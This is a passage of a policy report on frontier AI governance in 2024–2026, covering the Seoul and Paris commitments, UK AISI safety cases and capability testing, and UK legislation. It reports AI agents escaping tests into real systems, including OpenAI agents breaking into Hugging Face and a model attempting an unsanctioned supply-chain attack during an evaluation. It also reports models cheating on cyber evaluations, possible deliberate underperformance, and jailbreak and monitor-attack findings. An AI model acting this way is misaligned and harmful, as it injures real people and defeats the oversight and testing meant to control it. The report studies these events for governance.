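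Under the commitments, companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Among the first sixteen signers, Naver and Samsung Electronics had their headquarters in South Korea and Cohere had its in Canada. None had its headquarters in Japan, Singapore or the UK (Google DeepMind is in London, but Google signed). The UK had done the most to write down the idea, but it was not the home government of any signer, so its input depended on companies choosing to treat it as a trusted actor. The UK Government said at the time that developers would also take input from safety institutes, although the commitments do not mention institutes by name.

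Under the Seoul commitments, each signer was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. METR's count of companies with frameworks rose from three in 2024 to twelve in its later comparison, and the Seoul promise is the most likely explanation for much of that increase.

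### What became of the ministers' pledge

Governments had the same deadline as the companies and missed it. Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged the signatories to start work there on shared risk-management frameworks, "beginning with risk thresholds". But France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety towards AI adoption. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* concluded that the final declaration included no substantial commitments to AI safety. Business Standard reported that 58 countries signed the declaration and that the UK and the United States refused.

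Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that Paris "ignored" the Seoul promises entirely. This is fair to the declaration but slightly unfair to the event, where the UK's institute and the OECD held an expert session on thresholds, summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. People from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office compared AI with industries that set numerical limits. US aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

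Some participants doubted that anyone could set a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. Aviation has long accident records and aircraft have a single purpose, whereas frontier models are new, change constantly and can perform a wide range of tasks, so there is little past data and no fixed list of ways they can fail. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. Capability thresholds are easier to test against, but someone still has to decide how much risk a given test score represents, and developers do this in different ways. Participants also noticed that company frameworks tend to cover the same three areas (weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy) and warned against groupthink.

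The session ended with open questions, and the organisers gave an email address for anyone working on them. One question was what actions should follow "if thresholds are crossed", so nine months after the ministers' pledge, the experts whom officials had convened were still asking about the second half of an if-then commitment.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, and the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) had listed the dates as the 19th and 20th. That summit did not give governments shared thresholds either. When leaders met again in Paris that November, their list of the earlier work they were building on included the companies' Seoul commitments but not the ministers' statement, the 2025 Paris declaration or anything from India.

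The difficulty of measurement is only part of the reason. A company that defines an intolerable risk is limiting its own conduct, but a government that agrees to a shared definition of severe risk will be asked what it intends to do when a model meets that definition. None of the 27 governments had said what they would do, and few had the legal power to do much. A dispute over safety between the summit's hosts and the two countries with the best-staffed institutes also made the pledge easier to forget.

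### A network for testing

One Seoul promise about government bodies did take effect. In a statement of intent, leaders of ten countries, including all five covered here, and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. Members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and it has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

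The new name reasonably describes what the leaders had asked for. Their statement proposes that institutes exchange or jointly create evaluations, data sets and criteria, share information about what models can do, and promote international standards. Singapore has since led members in joint testing exercises. According to the Paris text of November 2026, the network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions.

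All of this work concerns the "if" in if-then commitments. It is useful because capability thresholds are only as good as the tests behind them, and two countries cannot share a threshold if their tests give different results for the same model. However, the Seoul statement has no procedure for an institute to follow when it finds a dangerous capability. The institute may tell the developer and its own ministers, and the other members may hear about it, but the statement sets out no further steps.

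The network probably matters more as a channel for what DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure. Staff of the institutes now meet, test the same models and read each other's papers, including UK AISI's papers on safety cases. Ideas that spread this way may never appear in a declaration, so they are harder to trace.

### The calls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests and into real systems that summer, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), including Mark Carney for Canada and Lawrence Wong for Singapore. The first of its three requests is for companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. The third is for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states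 when capability thresholds are crossed".

Here heads of government use the companies' own term, capability threshold, and say that states would meet if a model crossed one. This is an if-then commitment with an undefined condition, because the leaders did not say which capabilities counted, at what level or who would measure them. They also asked only that countries "explore" the institution that would call the meeting. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that a UN special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. However, the Finnish ministry described the summit's main message more broadly, saying that AI should be human-centric and well governed.

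The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron's government hosted on 9 November, goes further on some points. Canada was among its first signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and says the list is still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, lists nine governments, now including Japan and the UK. South Korea and Singapore are on neither list. In the Canadian copy, signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ by one word, adding verification to those areas.

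Developers who signed the Paris Call promise "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The text gives restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples. The promise covers unreleased models, which many earlier promises had treated lightly. However, the declaration does not say when a developer should use these mechanisms, and the word "threshold" does not appear in it. The Seoul commitments had included both a promise to stop and a condition that would trigger it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted the lack of shared risk limits and reported the complaint of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the call lacks teeth.

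The Paris Call is stronger than the Seoul text, though, on who judges developers. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. Under the Seoul text, each company was the judge of its own thresholds and outsiders gave views as appropriate. The developers' own paragraph, later in the Call, softens the Paris promise, since they support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The larger difficulty is that where no national authority has set a standard for frontier models, a developer can comply strictly without doing anything new.

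## Safety cases and capability testing at the UK's AI Security Institute

Britain has no legal standard for frontier models, but since 2023 it has had a government laboratory that could help to write one. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, mainly tests new models before and after release, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). It also publishes research on safety cases, which are arguments a developer might make that a model is safe. Developers cooperate voluntarily. Thresholds for dangerous AI abilities were new in 2023, but British engineers had been writing safety cases for decades.

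### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Two years later Parliament passed a law requiring a licence to run a commercial reactor. Operators have to justify their plants to specialist inspectors, and the analysis they use to do so became known as a safety case.

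Offshore oil operators did not have to submit safety cases when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. His 1990 report criticised government inspections as superficial and recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation. It also recommended a different regulator because the Department of Energy was promoting oil production as well as policing its safety. Under regulations introduced in 1992, an operator needed the Health and Safety Executive to accept its safety case, which had to show that it had reduced major risks to as low as reasonably practicable.

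This approach puts the burden of proof on the operator. An inspector with a checklist can only look for faults that someone anticipated, whereas an operator that has to argue that its own installation is safe must think about how that installation could fail. This is attractive for AI because nobody in government can write a checklist for models that change every few months. But the offshore rules also depend on a regulator that understands the argument and can reject it.

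*Safety cases at AISI*, a post UK AISI published in August 2024, takes its formal definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The post also credits two companies whose frameworks already contained the idea. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of safeguards for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its deployment measures.

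The institute also changed the definition of a safety case. Its version refers to a particular "training or deployment context", while the Ministry of Defence's does not mention development separately. Unlike an aircraft that is still being designed, an AI model can cause harm before it is finished.

Researchers outside government helped to make the connection. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues (2024) pointed to practice in aviation and nuclear power and argued that safety cases could serve both company self-regulation and government regulation. Marie Buhl gave a GovAI address on the paper in October 2024, and by February 2025 she was writing about safety cases on the institute's blog. This is an example of what DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure. Aviation and nuclear engineers use safety cases in many countries, so a purely British account would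 be too simple.

### How an inability argument works

In November 2024 the institute published a template for an "inability" argument, the simplest kind of safety case. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm, whatever its users or the model itself might try to do. AISI describes the template as a guide to writing part of a safety case showing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The template divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for a test result to support it.

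Suppose a developer's broad claim is that releasing a model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer first describes *risk models*, which are accounts of who might attack whom and how the model would help. One might describe a novice who uses the model to break into a small company, and another an experienced team that uses it to find unknown flaws in common software. For each risk model, the developer chooses *proxy tasks*, which are laboratory exercises that stand in for the real attack. The developer then sets the test conditions, such as the tools and computing time available to the model, and reports the results.

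The argument is that if an attack needs a certain skill, and a model fails an easier exercise that uses the same skill, then the model cannot carry out the attack. The failure proves very little if attackers can do without the skill, or if the exercise is harder than the attack.

A good safety case also records what engineers call defeaters, the doubts that could defeat each step. The table gives invented examples for the novice attacker.

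| Step | What the developer claims | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The listed scenarios cover every serious way the model could help | An attacker finds a use that nobody listed |
| Proxy tasks | A novice would have to exploit a known flaw in a web server | The novice tricks an employee into giving up a password instead |
| Test conditions | The model had tools as good as an attacker would have | Better tools or more computing time would have led to success |
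| Results | The model failed every attempt | There were too few attempts, or the model underperformed on purpose |

A model that fails a task ten times in a row may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so ten failures are compatible with a success rate of roughly one in four, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Failure on many different tasks is much better evidence of inability than repeated failure on one.

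Doubts also accumulate, because the conclusion needs every step to hold. To use made-up figures, a reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the four steps, and who thinks the doubts are independent, should be only about 81% sure of the whole argument (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). That is not very reassuring for a risk of mass casualties. The institute's researchers count putting real numbers on such confidence among the unsolved problems.

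Inability arguments also stop working once a model gains the dangerous ability. In its August 2024 post, the institute considered them sufficient for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. It expected that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. If a model has the dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that safeguards work or that the model won't use the ability, and both are harder to show than failure on a test. In May 2025, the institute published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

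### What a safety case adds to a company framework

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, which the institute published in February 2025, explains how safety cases relate to company frameworks. A framework contains principles for all of a company's models, which might include a ban on releasing any model above a certain level of risk. A safety case applies those principles to one model. It defines what "safe" means for that model, presents the evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim that the model is safe.

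Under the proposed procedure, the author sends the safety case to a red team to attack. The red team can send it back with criticisms or pass it to a decision-maker, who can also reject it. The document stays in use after release. If somebody posts a new jailbreak on social media, for example, the response team can check whether the safety case allowed for that kind of attack and whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

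Buhl and colleagues thought that safety cases were probably most useful for decisions inside companies, though developers might later share them with third parties or publish them in some form. This is the biggest difference from the offshore rules, under which the operator writes the safety case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. In the institute's version, the red team and the decision-maker can both belong to the developer. In Acharya's terms, the institute has pruned the regulator's veto, presumably because it had no such power. *Emerging processes*, the British paper of 2023, had at least suggested that developers send the authorities an assessment before training.

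The institute also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. Its researchers did not know how to phrase the top-level claim, how far a test result generalises, or whether future models would deliberately underperform in tests. In the meantime, they wrote *sketches*, which are detailed guesses at the argument for a particular system, and *templates*, which developers can fill in. By August 2024 the institute had started research on sketches with two frontier AI companies and several research groups. It argued that a detailed guess is easier to check for gaps than a vague argument, even when some details turn out to be wrong.

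OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its proposal concerns training, the stage that the institute had added to the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case two years earlier. This doesn't show that the institute influenced OpenAI, which already had reason to worry about unreleased models after its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

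### The Nimrod objection

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, so the best chance of preventing the accident was lost. Those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and the work became a matter of producing paperwork to confirm it. BAE Systems left a large share of the listed hazards unresolved without making this clear to its customer, and QinetiQ approved work it had not properly checked. The Ministry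 of Defence, whose definition of a safety case UK AISI now quotes, accepted the result.

The objection applies fairly strongly to AI. People assigned to argue that a product is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, particularly when a release date is close. They may assume a chatbot is safe because millions of people have used it without catastrophe, just as they might with an aircraft that has a long service record. A long document can also persuade executives and ministers that somebody has dealt with a problem when nobody has.

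Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. The review proposed calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what might go wrong, and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. It also recommended that the people who operate a system write its case, rather than distant consultants. The institute similarly wants AI developers to look for evidence that their systems are unsafe as well as evidence that they are safe, including by using capable red teams that have good reason to succeed.

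This answer is reasonable on what a safety case contains but weaker on who checks it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser too, and a bad safety case can pass in much the same way if a developer chooses its own red team and makes the final decision. Still, a written argument gives outsiders something specific to dispute. METR could challenge part of Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic had set out its reasoning and shared the evidence.

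### How the institute measures capability

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public analysis of the trends in its testing. It covers more than 30 systems over two years. In its first year, AISI concentrated its testing on models likely to match or surpass the best available.

The institute's methods range from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic. Automatically graded question sets measure knowledge. Long-form tasks require a complete piece of work, such as step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment. Agent tasks put the model in a simulated environment, such as a network of computers to attack. In uplift studies, people attempt a task with or without a model's help. Experts also try to break the safeguards, and other studies examine how chatbots affect their users. The institute normally ran each task ten times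 per model.

| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a human over an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, third quarter of 2025 |
| Length of cyber task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
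| Success on tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5%, 2023 | 60%, 2025 |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The length of cyber tasks that models could complete, measured by the institute's estimate of the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute treated eight months as an upper bound, so the doubling may have been faster. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete any expert-level cyber task, meaning one that typically requires a person to have more than ten years of experience. Models still did poorly on longer simulated attacks. The institute published results for the first three stages of one nine-stage network, and success rates stayed low on the second and third.

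On open-ended biology questions, models scored up to 60% higher than people with relevant PhDs. The experts averaged only 38%, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61% (0.38 × 1.6). On questions about troubleshooting experiments, the best systems scored almost 90% higher than experts who scored 44%, or around 83%. The questions were hard by design. Language models graded the troubleshooting answers, a method that the institute is still trying to validate.

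An uplift study measured danger more directly. People without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The change in success rate depends on how well the internet group did. If, hypothetically, 20% of that group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25, and 4.7 times those odds corresponds to a success rate of 54%. If only 5% had succeeded, the rate with a model would have been about 20%. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but in the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed.

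This makes an inability argument hard to sustain in biology, at least one claiming that a model gives novices no real help. The case for releasing such a model therefore has to depend on safeguards. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model with a publicly known trick, but over seven hours, about forty times as long, to jailbreak a model released six months later with a new attack. But safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest, and other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get through. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is harder still to protect because users can easily remove its refusals.

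The institute also showed that a test can easily understate a model's ability. After it spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold (the instructions and tools around it), the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the computing budget it had needed with the old one. In a safety case, this is direct evidence for the doubt about test conditions, because a developer that tested the same model with the old scaffold would have honestly reported a lower ability.

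The Trends Report sets no government threshold at which a developer must act. It compares models with human experts, and its results do not identify individual models or developers, so readers cannot use them to check a particular company's claims. The institute does assess models against "labs' own risk thresholds". Government scientists therefore help to determine whether the condition in a company's if-then commitment has been met, but the company still sets that condition and decides how to respond. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings will inform policy and help companies make deployment decisions.

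### Results since the report, and an accident

Newer tests have made several of the figures out of date. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, that the rate had accelerated, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. That spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. In July the institute found that the latest open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. When a company's model reaches a threshold in its framework, that gap is roughly the time before a similar ability is available without the company's safeguards.

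The institute also found more reasons to distrust test scores. Most evaluations cap an agent's computing time, and raising the cap changed both the measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look better at the intended task than it is, although the ability to break a test's rules is itself worrying.

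The testing itself then caused harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, disclosed by the institute in August, in which agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people. Testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. A later investigation examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install.

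The incident shows a conflict in the inability argument. Testers get the strongest evidence that a model cannot do harm by giving it everything an attacker would have, but if the model can do harm after all, the test itself can cause it. A safety case for a very capable model may therefore need a separate safety case for its evaluations.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that before resuming them it would tighten control of internet access, set up monitoring of evaluations as they run, and reassess how it designs them. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation activity. This process was much like what an if-then commitment would require of a developer, except that the institute chose the conditions after the accident rather than in advance.

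### The October 2026 paper on best practice

AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026, three weeks after the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. The institute warned that progress in AI had outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while models were still in development. It set out the technical practices and controls it considered most urgent and offered to develop them with companies and other governments' technical bodies.

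The focus on development is a change from the institute's early role of testing models around the time of release. Its own repairs after the August incident are examples of such controls. Restricting an agent's internet access and watching it in real time make as much sense during a company's training runs as in a government laboratory. The institute had also begun testing the monitors that AI companies use internally, and in July it published early lessons from attacking them.

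The institute says in the paper that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and presents its advice as a contribution to an industry-wide effort that could later inform formal technical standards. Developers face no penalty for ignoring it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published five weeks after the paper, listed the lack of a requirement for safety evidence before release among the gaps in the British system.

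As of early December 2026, the institute's practices remain advice. But if the British government recognised a standard based on the institute's paper, developers that signed the Paris Call would be publicly committed to following it, even without an act of Parliament, because signatories promise to comply with national standards.

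## The UK's voluntary arrangements and its unpassed AI safety law

No British law requires developers to give UK AISI access to unreleased models, so the institute can test one only if the developer agrees. It also cannot delay a release if its tests go badly. Labour, which won the July 2024 general election, had promised a law to bind the developers of the most powerful models. Parliament had not passed one by early December 2026, although ministers had proposed covering some developers in a bill on the cybersecurity of essential services such as energy and water.

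### Access by agreement

The arrangement dates from the second day of the Bletchley summit, when a group of governments and leading AI companies backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. In 2025 the UK signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In practice a company gives the institute early access to a model, receives the institute's findings, and decides for itself what to fix and when to release the model.

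Under the voluntary arrangements, companies get testing from people who can draw on government expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and the government learns about new models before the public does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, though nobody can say how many the companies would have found themselves.

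Britain's voluntary access to new models proved vulnerable to intervention by the US government. In late 2024 the British institute and its US counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a Telegraph report, presents the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety work.

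In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access". The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. Although the minister said "retain", the institute had apparently lost access for more than two weeks. By the time of the statement, its scientists were testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

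The companies were not bound by any contract. The Seoul commitments had invited developers to consult their home governments, which for most leading developers means the US government. When the American and British governments wanted different things, the companies had good reason to follow the one that can regulate them at home.

The order of testing also matters. If British scientists receive a model only after an American review that ends the day before release, attackers will be able to look for the same flaws at almost the same time.

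### The law that ministers promised

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which founded the institute, chose not to legislate early. Its 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, who would apply broad principles without new legal powers. By February 2024 ministers accepted that binding rules would eventually be necessary, but they wanted officials to understand the risks better first.

Labour's 2024 manifesto went further and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in weaker terms and named no bill. Neither text specified what would trigger a duty or what a company would then have to do. The manifesto pledge was aimed at a small group of companies and contained no capability threshold.

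In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, added detail to the pledge by planning to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into an independent body. This would have been an unusually direct way to turn company commitments into law, because it would have kept the promises largely unchanged and altered only the consequences of breaking them.

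No such law followed. After Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, British ministers reportedly grew wary of rules that his administration might resent. By that summer they preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright but would have to wait for a later session of Parliament. A plan to require testing before release also lapsed while Keir Starmer was prime minister. Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by September 2026. When he took office, the AI Security Institute was admired but still needed developers' consent to test their models.

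By not passing a law in 2025, the government may have missed the chance to hold developers to the Seoul commitments as most of them then understood them, including the promise to stop "in the extreme". Anthropic had already rewritten its policy by the time Burnham took office, so that its duty to delay depends on its rivals.

### Demands for emergency powers

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, British politicians began asking for more than voluntary commitments. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The same day, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict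 access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government had rejected this "kill switch" by 11 September. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system was still available or was developed elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

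This argument applies to some dangers, since a British block would not stop a criminal abroad from using a model to attack British computers. It is weak when a model that British hospitals or banks rely on starts to behave dangerously, because switching it off in Britain would remove most of the danger to their patients and customers.

In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The minister was much less open to legislation at the Labour Party conference. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports Narayan's claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model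 there. Narayan said he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but the usual remedy is for the owner to sue, which is different from a ban. Another limit is where the training happens. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any had taken place in the UK. Even a ban on training in Britain would not cover models that companies train in California and sell to British customers.

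### The speech of 12 October

Narayan (2026) set out the government's programme in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The speech opens with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The state then appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded from this that governments need expert institutions as well as laws.

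The comparison also weakens his argument, because an act of Parliament allowed those inspectors to enter a mill whether or not its owner agreed, while UK AISI has more than a hundred technical specialists but no right of entry.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" without relying on law alone. Narayan's statement to Parliament the same day gives the measures:

- The government will extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments.
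- Officials will plan how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- Ministers will consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance so that organisations identify and report near misses.
- The government will explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify a developer's claims about its systems.

The software programme and the response plan concern the government itself, and changes to the bill would mainly affect organisations that run essential services. The government announced no measure for developers of frontier models, but told them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

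That sentence has the form of an if-then commitment, but it is a minister's request, and no company has made the commitment. It is stricter than Anthropic's present policy in one way, because it makes no exception for competition. But the developer decides what counts as adequate control and faces no consequences for getting it wrong. The institute's paper on best practice, published the same afternoon, added technical detail for developers but no new obligations.

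### The amendment of 19 October

The bill updates 2018 regulations that put a European Union directive on network security into British law and impose security duties on operators of essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* explains that the bill adds data centres and around 1,000 IT service providers, and allows 12 sector regulators to designate "critical suppliers". Organisations within its scope would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan, the minister, had earlier defended keeping the bill narrow, saying in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* that it concentrates on services whose failure could threaten life and that "the scope of the Bill is tight".

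On 19 October the government tabled an amendment about AI, and accounts of it differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest change that will help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith's hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

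Smith reads the power as reaching AI developers through the supply chain. If an energy company uses an AI model, the bill could cover the model's developer as one of the company's critical suppliers. It could also cover a developer whose open-weight model someone else has built into a product.

Both accounts could be right, because ministers often take wide powers for a narrow stated purpose. Until they write the secondary legislation, nobody can say which developers will have which duties. Smith also complains that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day for real scrutiny. That is a fair objection to a power this broad. Scrutiny of the later regulations will only partly make up for the lost time, since Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them.

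If the broader reading holds, this would be the first British law that could compel a frontier developer to test a model. Officials have added AI to cybersecurity law that was originally European, rather than drawing on a company framework, and the law applies according to where a model is used, not how dangerous its capabilities are. A fairly weak model could bring its developer within the law by running a water company's pumps, while a model that gave novices real help with a biological weapon could stay outside it if no essential service used it.

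Another amendment proposed in the Lords would have legally required certain digital service providers, including cloud companies, to follow security guidance from UK AISI and the data protection regulator. It concerned the security of the providers' own networks, so it would not have required safety cases for models.

### The letters of 29 and 30 November

UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The directors reported that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They were "highly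 uncertain" but believed that capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

Under a company framework, a finding like this is supposed to have consequences. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, comes with a list of safeguards. The British government had no threshold of its own to compare the finding with, so Burnham had to decide from scratch what should follow. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls them guardrails:

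- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham suggested to the committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He followed up the same evening with a two-page letter, published as Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

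The principles address other governments first. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them, and UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Developers are asked to be transparent and offered independent evaluation by the institute. The Budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This funding strengthens the institute's ability to test models but gives it no more say over what happens after testing.

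Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator had published about its safety work. Burnham replied that the principles came partly from conversations with the companies, and that some people there believed intervention was necessary.

### The committee's ten gaps

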